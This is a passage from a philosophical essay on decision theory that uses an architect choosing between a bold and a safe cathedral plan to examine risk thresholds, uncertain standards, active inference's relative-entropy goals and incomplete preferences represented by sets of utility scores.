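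### Absolute moral rules under risk

Moral philosophers have studied the reverse of this difficulty, where the aim is to avoid some act whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit, whatever good it might do. This rule is clear when the facts are certain, but courts are never certain. If the rule forbids any risk of punishing the innocent, no court may convict anybody, but if it forbids punishment only when innocence is certain, it will almost never apply. The natural middle course seems to be to forbid punishment when the probability of innocence is above some threshold.

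*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) presents an objection to thresholds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also sets out. In the example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman's moral theory requires killing deliberate aggressors to save others but absolutely forbids killing someone who is unaware of the danger.

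Suppose the theory permits up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot either skier alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. Applying the limit to each shot separately would permit shooting both, but it would still forbid killing both with a single bullet, since that one shot would carry the whole 15% risk. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

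Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the limit should apply to each person who might be wronged. Each skier faces only an 8% risk of being killed while innocent, so the marksman may shoot both. But the conflict returns when several acts each put the same person at risk. Huemer also objects that, under this rule, it is better to expose many people to a risk just below the limit than one person to a risk just above it. With a limit of 10%, a 9% risk of death for each of a hundred people, nine of whom would die on average, would be better than an 11% risk for one.

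Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that any rule forbidding acts above a fixed level of risk, whether or not it measures risk with probabilities, will permit some acts individually but forbid them together. The proof assumes that the moral value of each feature of an act does not depend on its other features. Such a rule also fails when every available act is above the limit, because it forbids them all even if one is plainly less wrong than the rest and does just as much good.

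Lee-Stronach therefore defends rules that compare the available acts with one another. Under one of these, a lexicographic rule, the agent first does as well as possible by the standard of what is right and considers other benefits only to break ties. This removes the threshold and the contradictions that came with it. But Lee-Stronach accepts that under this rule any prospect of doing right, "no matter how slight", takes priority over any prospect of doing good, however certain. The architect who gambled on a one-in-a-million chance of the ideal followed a rule with the same structure.

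The other approach keeps ordinary expected utility but puts an upper limit on the total value of the lesser good. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach defend it in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, however many lives it would save, but a risk of up to 10% of killing one is permissible if it would save enough lives.

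In the skier case, this approach gives the same result whether the marksman shoots both skiers with one bullet or two. Suppose saving ten people is worth 60, saving twenty is worth 85, and each skier shot subtracts 50 because of a 5% chance that the skier is innocent. Shooting one skier then has an expected value of 60 − 50 = 10, and shooting both has an expected value of 85 − 100 = −15. The marksman should therefore save one group of ten and let the other die, although the second group has as much at stake as the first. Lee-Stronach acknowledges the need to explain why a benefit to one person should count for less because others also benefit.

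An architect could value churches in the same way. Suppose the ideal is worth 1, the shell is worth 0, and n decent churches are together worth 0.5(1 − 0.8ⁿ). Then one decent church is worth 0.1, eight are worth about 0.42, and no number is worth as much as 0.5. He would never trade a certain ideal for any number of decent churches, but he would give up the bold plan for eight of them. This valuation preserves much of the ideal's priority and restores continuity, but it requires cardinal values, which he says he doesn't have.

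Lee-Stronach justifies both approaches on the grounds that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If someone makes a society happy by torturing a child, the happiness may count little or not at all in the act's favor. This is plausible for torture, but it doesn't carry over well to cathedrals, because a new roof keeps a congregation just as dry even if the architect gave up a masterpiece to build it.

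### An uncertain standard

So far the architect has known that only the ideal counts as success. He might instead be unsure what standard the building must meet. Suppose a bishop will inspect the finished building and decide whether to accept it as the cathedral. The ideal would certainly pass and the shell would certainly fail, but the compromise might pass or fail.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that maximising the chance of meeting such a standard can produce exactly the same choices as maximising expected utility. Let T be the worst building that the bishop would accept, and let U(x) be the probability that building x is at least as good as T. If a plan produces building x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its chance of passing is

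p₁P(x₁ passes, given that x₁ results) + … + pₙP(xₙ passes, given that xₙ results)

Now assume that the bishop's standard is independent of which building results. Each conditional probability is then just U(x), and the chance of passing becomes

p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ)

This is the formula for expected utility, with each outcome's score equal to its chance of meeting the standard. The architect needed only a ranking of buildings and ordinary probabilities to derive it.

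The ideal scores 1 and the shell scores 0, so the bold plan has a 40% chance of passing. The safe plan's chance is the probability that the compromise passes. The safe plan is therefore better if that probability is above 40% and worse if it is below.

Conversely, if the architect's choices between lotteries give the compromise a score of 0.7, we can describe him as having to meet a standard that has a 70% chance of being set at the compromise and a 30% chance of being set at the ideal. With more buildings, the chance that the standard is set at a given level is the score at that level minus the score at the level below. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) proves the corresponding result for Savage's theory, in which probabilities are degrees of belief. Choices that satisfy the axioms therefore cannot show whether an agent is maximising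 expected utility or its chance of meeting an independent, uncertain standard.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi call the score "a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment". Whether a building meets the standard depends only on which of the two ranks higher, and the score is the probability that the building meets it. On this reading, a score of 0.7 measures a 70% chance of meeting the standard, which is a new answer to the old dispute over what such scores measure. An architect who demands a high chance of the ideal before giving up the compromise may then just think that a low standard is likely. He need not dislike risk or feel strongly about the compromise.

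### When the standard depends on the outcome

The independence assumption can easily fail. In Bordley and LiCalzi's example, an investor wants a stock portfolio to earn enough, but a return that is enough when inflation is low may be too little when inflation is high. The same return should then count for more when inflation is low, so a single score for it will be misleading.

A similar problem could arise for the architect if the economy affects both his building and the bishop. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and the compromise would satisfy the bishop with probability 0.2 in a boom and 0.8 in a slump, so its overall score is 0.5. One contractor will deliver the compromise in a boom but leave a shell in a slump, and another will do the reverse. Averaging the scores gives each contractor 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the chance of satisfying the bishop is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 with the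 first and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the second.

This dependence would not affect the choice between the bold plan and the safe one, because in either economy the ideal passes, the shell fails, and the safe plan gives the compromise. A standard that changes with the plan itself causes more trouble, for example if the bishop has seen the bold drawings and now finds the compromise dull. The chance of meeting the standard is still well defined, but it may no longer match the expected value of any fixed set of scores. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) describes expected utility as the special case in which the standard and the option are independent.

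Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that a shifting standard could explain preferences that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, such as Allais's. They suppose that people expect a lower standard when their prospects improve. The architect whose preference changed with the city licence would fit this pattern if he thinks the compromise will probably do when he has the licence but doubts it when he doesn't. But Bordley and LiCalzi observe that people commonly raise their expectations when offered something promising and lower them when offered something poor. Both patterns are possible, and a theory that can accommodate either one doesn't explain them until someone measures how the standard changes.

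### Whether the score has gone

Bordley and LiCalzi regard whether to use utilities or uncertain standards as a matter of convenience. They are right as far as predicting choices goes, since both descriptions give the same predictions whenever independence holds. They also report that earlier decision theorists called utilities "preference probabilities" but kept them separate from real probabilities because utilities lacked the observable event that a standard is supposed to provide.

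If a real bishop decides whether the church passes, the architect can compare plans by their chance of approval instead of by a score. He can estimate that chance from the bishop's past rulings. If three out of ten comparable churches passed, he might put the compromise's chance at about 30% and choose the bold plan. His reason would then not depend on his own attitude to gambles, which is what someone asking for advice wants. But he would also have to accept that only approval matters, so if the bishop would approve the compromise, the ideal is no better. A builder working to a contract could accept this more easily than an artist with a vision.

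Without a bishop, it is less clear what the standard could be. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer several readings, including what the agent could get by walking away from the decision and what someone in its position could fairly expect, but they admit that none is completely convincing. If the standard is the architect's own ideal and he knows what it requires, the compromise scores 0 and the choice is all-or-nothing again. If he asks whether he could live with the compromise in ten years, he is making a forecast about himself that he can check later. But if nothing could reveal whether the compromise was good enough, he can set the probability that it was only by asking what chance of the ideal he would accept instead, and that probability is the same number as the old score.

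## Scoring outcomes by their closeness to the ideal

An architect without a bishop might still try to score each building by how far it falls short of the ideal. This measure would have to rank the lesser buildings and determine how much closeness the architect should give up for a chance of the ideal.

The economist Amartya Sen doubts that an ideal can even be used to rank outcomes. In a 2006 essay, reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, he criticised political philosophers, above all John Rawls, for concentrating on what a perfectly just society would be like. Sen writes that someone may regard the Mona Lisa as the best picture in the world without revealing how she would rank a Gauguin against a Van Gogh. Many rankings can have the same item at the top, just as four lesser buildings can be ordered in 24 ways below one ideal cathedral. He also thinks that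 a comparison doesn't need the ideal, since knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kanchenjunga with Mont Blanc.

Sen also rejects ranking societies by their distance from perfect justice, writing in *The Idea of Justice* (2008) that the procedure "does not — indeed cannot — work". Societies depart from perfect justice in different fields and in different ways within each field, and someone has to decide how to weigh these departures against one another. Likewise, a cathedral can fall short of the ideal in its structure or in its glass, and the glass can be too dull or too small. Even a perfect drawing of the ideal cathedral doesn't show how to weigh dull glass against a low vault.

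Some ideals come with rules for ranking the outcomes that fall short of them. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, replies that Rawls's theory includes such rules, which put basic liberties before equality of opportunity, and equality of opportunity before the distribution of wealth. A society that violates basic liberties is therefore less just than one that respects them, however each distributes its wealth. Valentini accepts that these rules leave some pairs unranked, because they don't determine how to trade one basic liberty against another. An architect who knows why the vault should be high and the glass bright could rank some lesser buildings in the same way. Ngo's architect has a sense of how the parts fit together, and so probably knows some reasons of this kind.

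An ideal may also help someone find the standard of comparison. A reply to Sen in La Vie des idées (2010) points out that everybody knows to rank mountains by height, whereas choosing the standard is part of the problem in justice. The architect may discover what he values in churches partly by imagining a perfect one. Once he has the standard, though, he can compare two churches directly, as Sen recommends.

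### When a closer building is a worse one

Suppose the ideal cathedral has a stone vault and flying buttresses to hold up its walls, but the city refuses to sell the land for the buttresses.

| | Stone vault | Timber roof |
|---|---|---|
| With buttresses | The ideal | A sound church with needless buttresses |
| Without buttresses | The vault pushes the walls apart | A sound, plain church |

Suppose the ideal church has a stone vault and buttresses, and the existing church has a timber roof and no buttresses. Replacing the roof with a stone vault would correct one of these two differences, but the church would collapse without buttresses. An architect who measured closeness to the ideal by counting correct features would still rank this outcome above leaving the timber roof in place.

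In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for its best possible state, meeting the remaining conditions is, in general, no longer desirable. Economists call this the general theory of second best. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2020) extends it well beyond economics, including to the choice of abstract moral and political principles.

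The theorem concerns rates of exchange. If the architect divides a fixed budget between glass, carving, an organ and a tower, the best division has a particular rate at which a little more of one feature makes up for a little less of another. Suppose a contract with the carvers' guild prevents him from reaching the ideal rate between glass and carving. As Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, he should still keep the ideal rate between the organ and the tower only if the features are separable, both in what they contribute to the whole and in how the budget limits them. Roughly, this means that each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the others, but in a cathedral it does.

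Schwarz thinks the theorem is compatible with the advice to get as close to an ideal as possible. The theorem concerns the rates between features, so the best achievable cathedral may still have exactly the ideal amount of glass. He also thinks the advice holds if we measure closeness in basic goods, which are things that are valuable in themselves. If a building's total value is the sum of the values of its basic goods, and more of each is always better, then the best achievable building is also the closest to the ideal.

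If more is not always better, an outcome closer to the ideal can be worse than one further away. In Schwarz's example, the ideal amount of something is 7 and only amounts below 6 are available, but 2 is better than nearly 6. An architect who wanted seven chapels and has room for five might do better with two, one on each side.

But Schwarz's defence doesn't give the architect a new source for his score. If one church has better light and another has better acoustics, he can't tell which is closer to the ideal until he knows how much light and acoustics are worth. He therefore can't use closeness to the ideal to work out those values.

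### The same distances, different choices

Suppose the architect has solved this problem and has a distance from the ideal for every building. The ideal is at 0, the compromise at 0.5 and the shell at 1. To compare lotteries, he still has to decide how bad each distance is. He could count the loss as the distance itself, its square or its square root, and then choose the plan with the lower expected loss.

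| Loss | Bold plan | Safe plan | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.6 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Distance squared | 0.6 | 0.25 | Safe |
| Square root of distance | 0.6 | 0.71 | Bold |

The bold plan's expected loss is 0.6 for every positive power, because 0 and 1 don't change when raised to it. The safe plan's loss is 0.5 raised to the same power, so the bold plan has the lower expected loss when the power is below about 0.74. As the power approaches 0, the compromise counts as almost a total failure, as it did for the architect who cared only about full success. As the power grows, the compromise's loss approaches 0, and only the shell still counts as a loss.

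Under all three losses, the compromise is halfway between the ideal and the shell. The losses differ in how much worse an outcome far from the ideal is than one close to it, and neither the distances nor Alt's strength-of-preference score determines that.

The same problem arises for a quantity with a familiar unit, such as height. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn 2025) describes a paraglider who can try to climb either a 1 km mountain, with a 60% chance of success, or a 1.5 km mountain, with a 40% chance. Failure on either means ending up in a chasm at height 0, so the expected height is 0.6 km for both. If the paraglider values a height R at Rᶜ, the lower mountain is better when c is below 1 and the higher one is better when c is above 1. People who agree about the heights can therefore still choose differently if their values of c differ.

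### Goals as probability distributions

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, offers a distance that applies to whole lotteries. An agent's goal is a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it wants more. The agent separately forecasts where each plan will lead, and it favours plans whose forecasts are close to the goal, as Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*.

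The usual measure of closeness is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a plan gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, and the goal gives them p₁ to pₙ, the relative entropy is

D = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ)

where outcomes that the plan can't produce add nothing. It is 0 when the plan and the goal have the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Swapping the plan and the goal usually changes the result, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes it as measuring how far the agent expects to deviate from its preferred states.

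Since ln(q/p) = ln q − ln p, the formula splits into two parts:

D = −(q₁ ln p₁ + … + qₙ ln pₙ) − H

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

The sum in the first bracket is the expected log probability, the average logarithm of the goal's probabilities over the plan's outcomes. H is the plan's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its result is. An agent that minimises relative entropy therefore favours plans with high expected log probability and high entropy.

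Let the architect's goal give the ideal a probability of 0.90, the compromise 0.09 and the shell 0.01.

| Plan | Expected log probability | Entropy | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | −2.81 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| Safe | −2.41 | 0 | 2.41 |

The safe plan has the higher expected log probability, but the bold plan has the lower relative entropy, because its result is uncertain and the safe plan's isn't.

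The full measure in active inference, expected free energy, also rewards an agent for learning about its surroundings. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) notes that without the information-seeking terms, this measure reduces to KL control. The architect will see plainly which building he gets, and we assume he has nothing else to learn, so only relative entropy matters for him.

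### The score inside the distribution

Expected log probability is expected utility with the logarithm of each goal probability as the score. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, labels this quantity "expected utility". The architect's scores are about −0.11 for the ideal, −2.41 for the compromise and −4.61 for the shell. This puts the compromise 49% of the way from the shell to the ideal, above the 40% threshold, so the safe plan is better.

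The architect has to choose these numbers, because the ideal alone doesn't determine them. If he gave the ideal a probability of 1 and every other building 0, both plans would be infinitely far from the goal, since each can produce a building that has probability 0 under the goal. The comparison depends on how he divides the small remaining probability among the failures. Suppose he keeps the ideal at 0.90 but gives the compromise 0.099 and the shell 0.001. The order of the buildings is the same, but the relative entropies are now 3.51 for the bold plan and 2.31 for the safe one, so the safe plan is closer to the goal.

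Torresan and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify the goal distribution in advance, and that this is effectively designing a reward function. They tested agents that had to cross a small grid. For some agents, they set each square's goal probability according to its distance from the target. To do this, they first needed the distances and then a rule for turning them into probabilities.

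A common rule of this kind is exponential. It would make the probability of a building at distance d from the architect's ideal proportional to e^(−βd), where a larger β means a sharper goal. In expected utility, β would only set the unit of the score, so changing it could never reverse a choice, but with the entropy term it can. Up to a constant shared by both plans, the relative entropy is 0.6β − 0.67 for the bold plan and 0.5β for the safe plan. The bold plan is therefore better when β is below about 6.7, and the safe plan is better above that. A sharper goal puts more probability on the ideal, yet it leads the architect to choose the compromise, because it also makes the shell much less acceptable.

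A goal in the form of a full probability distribution thus contains both a cardinal score and a fixed unit. An architect who can't say how far the compromise lies between the shell and the ideal is no better able to say whether the compromise's probability should be 0.09 or 0.099.

### What the entropy term changes

Minimising relative entropy ranks a plan that matches the goal distribution above one that guarantees the ideal. A plan that is certain to produce the ideal has a relative entropy of ln(1/0.90), or about 0.11. A plan with a 90% chance of the ideal, a 9% chance of the compromise and a 1% chance of the shell matches the goal distribution exactly, so its relative entropy is 0. The architect would therefore turn down a guaranteed ideal for a gamble that could leave him with a shell. This violates stochastic dominance, which requires only a ranking of the outcomes, and seems a strong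 reason not to use relative entropy to choose between the two plans.

Torresan and colleagues saw a related problem in an experiment where agents started in one corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the opposite corner. Of the 256 possible plans, six succeeded. Agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing plans above successful ones. They had rarely tried those failing plans, so their forecasts for them were spread over many squares. A spread-out forecast is closer to a goal concentrated on one square than a confident forecast of a different square is. The architect's safe plan is rated poorly for the same reason, because it is certain to miss the ideal.

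This had some benefit for the agents in the grid, since trying an unfamiliar plan taught them where it led, and they had 200 attempts in which to use what they learned. An architect who builds only one cathedral can't apply what he learns from the shell to a second.

Kuhn disputes the claim, made by some supporters of active inference, that an agent maximising only expected utility won't look for information unless it is also rewarded for gaining it. In one example, a prize worth 1 lies in the left or right arm of a maze, and an agent that enters the wrong arm loses 1 and can't go back. The agent has time to look at a clue first. Guessing has an expected value of 0 and looking first has a value of 1, so an ordinary expected-utility agent will look. Similarly, if a survey of the ground could show whether the bold plan would succeed, the architect could build the ideal if it would and the compromise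 if it wouldn't. This would give him a 40% chance of the ideal and a 60% chance of the compromise, which stochastically dominates both original plans, so the survey is valuable to him even if he has only a ranking.

The entropy term also breaks independence. Recall the version in which the architect has a 25% chance of getting a licence and must otherwise leave a shell. With the original goal distribution, the results are as follows:

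| Situation | Bold plan | Safe plan | Closer to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence needed | 2.13 | 2.41 | Bold |
| 25% chance of a licence | 3.83 | 3.49 | Safe |

Independence requires the same order in both rows. Expected log probability favours the safe plan in both, so the change in order comes from entropy. The uncertainty about the licence gives the safe plan an entropy of 0.56. The bold plan's entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 because most of its probability is now on the shell.

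This is the reverse of Allais's pattern. An entropy term can produce Allais's pattern if it is subtracted from the score. For example, if the ideal scores 1, the compromise 0.35 and the shell 0, and a tenth of the entropy is subtracted, the safe plan scores higher without the licence (0.35 to 0.33) and the bold plan scores higher with it (0.07 to 0.03).

Theories of this kind go back at least to 1976, when J. R. Meginniss added an entropy term to expected utility to represent the utility of gambling, as *On the Utility of Gambling* recounts. Luce, Ng and colleagues (2008), in *Utility of gambling II*, derived a similar formula and showed that it can accommodate Allais's choices. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, give axioms for a more general form, in which an agent values a lottery at its expected utility minus a term that depends only on the probabilities,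 not the prizes. Entropy and the number of possible prizes are both examples of such a term.

Under Dong and Mononen's main axiom, if two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, replacing it in both with a prize that neither already gives must leave their order unchanged. They require an agent to respect stochastic dominance only between lotteries with the same list of probabilities, so the agent may reject a better lottery because it is more complicated. They cite some evidence that people do this, a 2025 study in which Goodman and Puri found people buying simple two-outcome bets when cheaper and better alternatives were available.

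So if real people care about uncertainty for its own sake, they often seem to dislike it, whereas an agent that minimises relative entropy seeks it. Changing the sign to make the agent avoid uncertainty would not help an architect who has no score, because these theories still average cardinal utilities before they subtract the penalty.

Kuhn examines how closely active inference and expected utility can agree. Active inference usually gives each outcome a goal probability proportional to e^R, where R is its reward. The paraglider is then indifferent between the mountains, because they have equal expected heights and equal entropies. An expected-utility agent could be cautious or adventurous instead. Active inference could allow for this by replacing R with the agent's own utility, but Kuhn thinks this would be hard to reconcile with the theory's aim of explaining behaviour in physical terms,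 without appeal to subjective values.

### How much of this applies to goal-models

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo writes that the distance between a belief and a goal makes no sense in terms of a utility function. But when the goal is a full probability distribution, the two ideas are closely related. Relative entropy, which measures this distance, contains a utility function, the logarithm of the goal's probabilities. It also adds a preference for uncertainty, which an architect has little reason to want.

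Ngo treats goals as models that generate observations and actions, but only "for now", because this leaves out how a mind's partial models come to agree. One formalism he considers, the probabilistic dependency graph, allows its parts to conflict and then finds the distribution least inconsistent with all of them. If the architect combined his views on structure, light and ornament this way, he would again have a full distribution and a score for every building. But Ngo is suspicious of any global measure of inconsistency and hopes that most conflicts between the parts can be resolved locally.

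A more local goal-model might give probabilities for the windows once the architect has chosen the nave, but assign no probability, and therefore no score, to an unfinished shell. The architect could use it to judge how well a set of windows fits the nave, but he couldn't calculate the relative entropy of the bold plan, because that plan has a 60% chance of ending in a building the model doesn't cover.

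## Leaving some pairs of lotteries unranked

If a goal-model gives an unfinished shell no score, the architect may have no preference between the bold plan and the safe plan without being indifferent between them. His preferences would then violate completeness.

Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory for agents who leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. Aumann did not think this made them irrational. He called completeness, the axiom that every pair must be ranked, "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023). He thought that, like some of the others, it describes real people inaccurately, but that unlike them it is also hard to accept as a standard people ought to meet.

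### Telling a gap from a tie

Suppose a better quarry raises the bold plan's chance of the ideal from 40% to 41%, which makes it better than the original bold plan. If the architect had been indifferent between the original and the safe plan, he would now have to prefer the improved plan to the safe one. If he still has no preference, the original and the safe plan were not equally good, and he has a gap in his preferences.

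Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) calls such an attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". Large improvements can still produce a preference. The architect may have no preference at 41% or at 60% but firmly prefer the bold plan at 85%.

The test can mislead in two ways. One percentage point may be too little for the architect to notice, although trying 50% and then 60% would deal with that. He may also have an exact threshold, say 55%, and not know where it is. This is harder to rule out, because he would hesitate over the same range of chances as an architect with a real gap. Those who think preferences are judgements can reply that a threshold he has never used and can't find by reflection is not a judgement of his. This will not convince someone who thinks preferences are hidden strengths of desire.

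The test doesn't work properly if the experimenter forces people to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem with the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply the data generally have to pick one of two answers even when they find the two incomparable, so a fully rational person may look like someone who makes random errors.

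### A set of scores in place of one

In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) developed von Neumann and Morgenstern's suggestion that utility could be a list of numbers. They replace the single score with a set of scores U. The agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M if and only if

EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every score u in U

The agent strictly prefers L if L also has the higher expected utility under at least one score. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) uses the same model and describes an agent as reserving judgement when two of its scores rank the lotteries in opposite orders.

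Suppose the ideal scores 1, the shell scores 0 and the compromise scores anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The safe plan's expected utility then lies anywhere in that range. The table compares the safe plan with bold plans that have different chances of achieving the ideal.

| Bold plan's chance of the ideal | Better plan if the compromise scores 0.2 | Better plan if it scores 0.8 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
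| 15% | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 40% | Bold | Safe | None |
| 41% | Bold | Safe | None |
| 85% | Bold | Bold | Bold |

The original plans fall into the gap, and so does the plan with the better quarry.

With the set of scores, the architect can still settle some choices that a bare ranking leaves open. One is between the bold plan and a new plan with a 30% chance of the ideal, a 60% chance of the compromise and a 10% chance of the shell. Neither plan stochastically dominates the other, because the bold plan has the higher chance of the ideal and the new plan has the higher chance of at least the compromise. The new plan's expected utility is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 at the lowest score for the compromise and 0.78 at the highest. Both are above the bold plan's 0.4, so the architect prefers the new plan. If the set contained every score that fits the ranking, he could rank plans only by stochastic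 dominance, and if it contained just one score, he would be using ordinary expected utility.

Aumann had looked instead for a single score that never contradicts the agent's preferences. It must give L a higher expected utility than M whenever the agent prefers L, and the same expected utility whenever the agent is indifferent. A score of 0.5 for the compromise would do. An earlier draft of the later paper, *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), points out that maximising such a score never leads the agent to choose an option when it prefers another available one, but that the score doesn't show which pairs the agent was unable to rank.

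Dubra and colleagues' theorem keeps transitivity and independence but needs a different continuity axiom. The usual one requires some chance of the ideal to be exactly as good as the compromise, and for this architect no chance is. The 2002 draft instead requires that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. The exact continuity condition matters. In 1964 Aumann corrected one of his own theorems, which was false as he had stated it but true under a stronger continuity condition.

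The theorem also shows how far the preferences determine the set of scores. Besides the usual changes of zero and unit, one can add or remove averages of other scores in the set without changing the preferences. If the plans are ranked the same way when the compromise scores 0.2 and when it scores 0.8, they are ranked that way for every score in between. An architect with only those two scores therefore has the same preferences as one with the whole range. This fits Ngo's picture of a mind as a parliament of partial models. A model of structure might score the compromise at 0.8 and a model of light at 0.2, and the architect would have a preference only when the two models agreed. Requiring unanimity avoids the cycles that majority voting among such models can produce.

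A set of scores is still an odd description of a hazy goal, because its edges are sharp. The architect has no preference when the bold plan offers a 79.9% chance of the ideal, but prefers it at 80%. He couldn't find one exact score for the compromise, and now he has to find two, the lowest and the highest. He can still answer the easy questions, though. If he is sure that he would refuse a 15% chance and accept an 85% chance, a set running from 0.15 to 0.85 will never attribute to him a preference he lacks between the safe plan and a gamble.

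### What the architect may choose

The architect has to build something even if he has no preference. One widely accepted rule permits any option that no other available option beats. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one option beats another if its expected utility is at least as high under every score in the set and higher under at least one. The architect may therefore choose either plan.

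Isaac Levi proposed a slightly different rule, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one score. The rules can give different results when there are three options. Suppose the architect may also toss a coin to choose between the plans, and his set contains only the two scores of his partial models.

| Option | Expected utility if the compromise scores 0.2 | Expected utility if it scores 0.8 |
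|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safe plan | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Coin toss between them | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first rule permits the coin toss because neither plan beats it under both scores, but Levi's rule forbids it because it is never the best option. If the set contains the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, Levi's rule permits the coin toss too, since all three options tie when the compromise scores 0.4. Yet both sets represent the same preferences between pairs of lotteries, so under Levi's rule those preferences don't determine what the architect may choose from a longer list.

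Some theorists want a rule that narrows the choice further. The Maxmin rule picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Although this rule is cautious, it favours the bold plan, whose expected utility is 0.4 whatever the compromise is worth, while the safe plan's may be only 0.2. But the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the shell stays at 0 but the compromise is fixed at 1, the ideal scores between 1.25 and 5. The bold plan's expected utility then runs from 0.5 to 2, the safe plan's is always 1, and the rule picks the safe plan. By Suppes and Zinnes's test, the rule's result is meaningless unless something in the goal fixes a common scale for all the scores.

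The architect may have to accept that his goal permits both plans. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists still ask that he be able to rank the remaining pairs without breaking the other rules of rationality. He can, because any single score from his set would rank them.

### Hare's puzzle about sweetening

Hare's puzzle shows that even this permissive view leads to a dispute. It needs two outcomes that the agent can't rank, so suppose that the architect has a gap between a tall, dark church and a low, bright one. A fine bell would improve either church, but not enough to make him prefer it to the other. A coin toss will decide which church the city gets, and he can choose between two arrangements:

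| Arrangement | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Without bells | Tall church | Bright church |
| With bells | Bright church and bell | Tall church and bell |

Each arrangement gives a 50% chance of each church, but the second always adds a bell, so by stochastic dominance he should choose the second. But if the coin lands heads, the second arrangement gives him the bright church with a bell, which he will not prefer to the tall church he would have got from the first. If it lands tails, the second gives him the tall church with a bell, which he will not prefer to the bright church. He knows in advance that the second arrangement will not get him a church he prefers to the one he would get from the first, so it seems he may choose either.

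According to *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Hare cautiously sided with judging each option by the probabilities of its outcomes, which favours the bells. Using the set of scores also favours the bells, because on each score a bell raises the value of both churches and therefore their average.

A defender of the other answer can appeal to deference, arguing that the architect should not prefer the arrangement with bells now because he knows that his better-informed self, who has seen the coin, will not prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply with a simpler case. Suppose the city will get the tall church either way, and the architect may have a bell added if the coin lands heads or have one added if it lands tails. His informed self will not be indifferent between these offers, because only one of them will have produced a bell.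 But before the toss he should be indifferent. So being sure that he will have an attitude later doesn't always justify adopting it now.

They also examine the thought that choices between gambles should serve preferences between final outcomes, so that a coin result counts for nothing when he prefers neither church. If he really treated such results as neutral, he could end up with cyclic preferences. Suppose a draw from three tickets decides which church he gets:

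| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tall and bell | Bright | Tall |
| Second | Tall | Tall and bell | Bright |
| Third | Bright | Tall | Tall and bell |

The first gamble gives a better church than the second on ticket 1, and he can't rank the churches on the other tickets, so he would prefer the first gamble. Likewise, he would prefer the second to the third because of ticket 2, and the third to the first because of ticket 3.

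Francis and Gustafsson suggest he should look at his reasons instead. Height is a reason for one arrangement on heads and for the other on tails. The same is true of light, so these reasons balance. That leaves the bells, which are a reason for the arrangement that has them.

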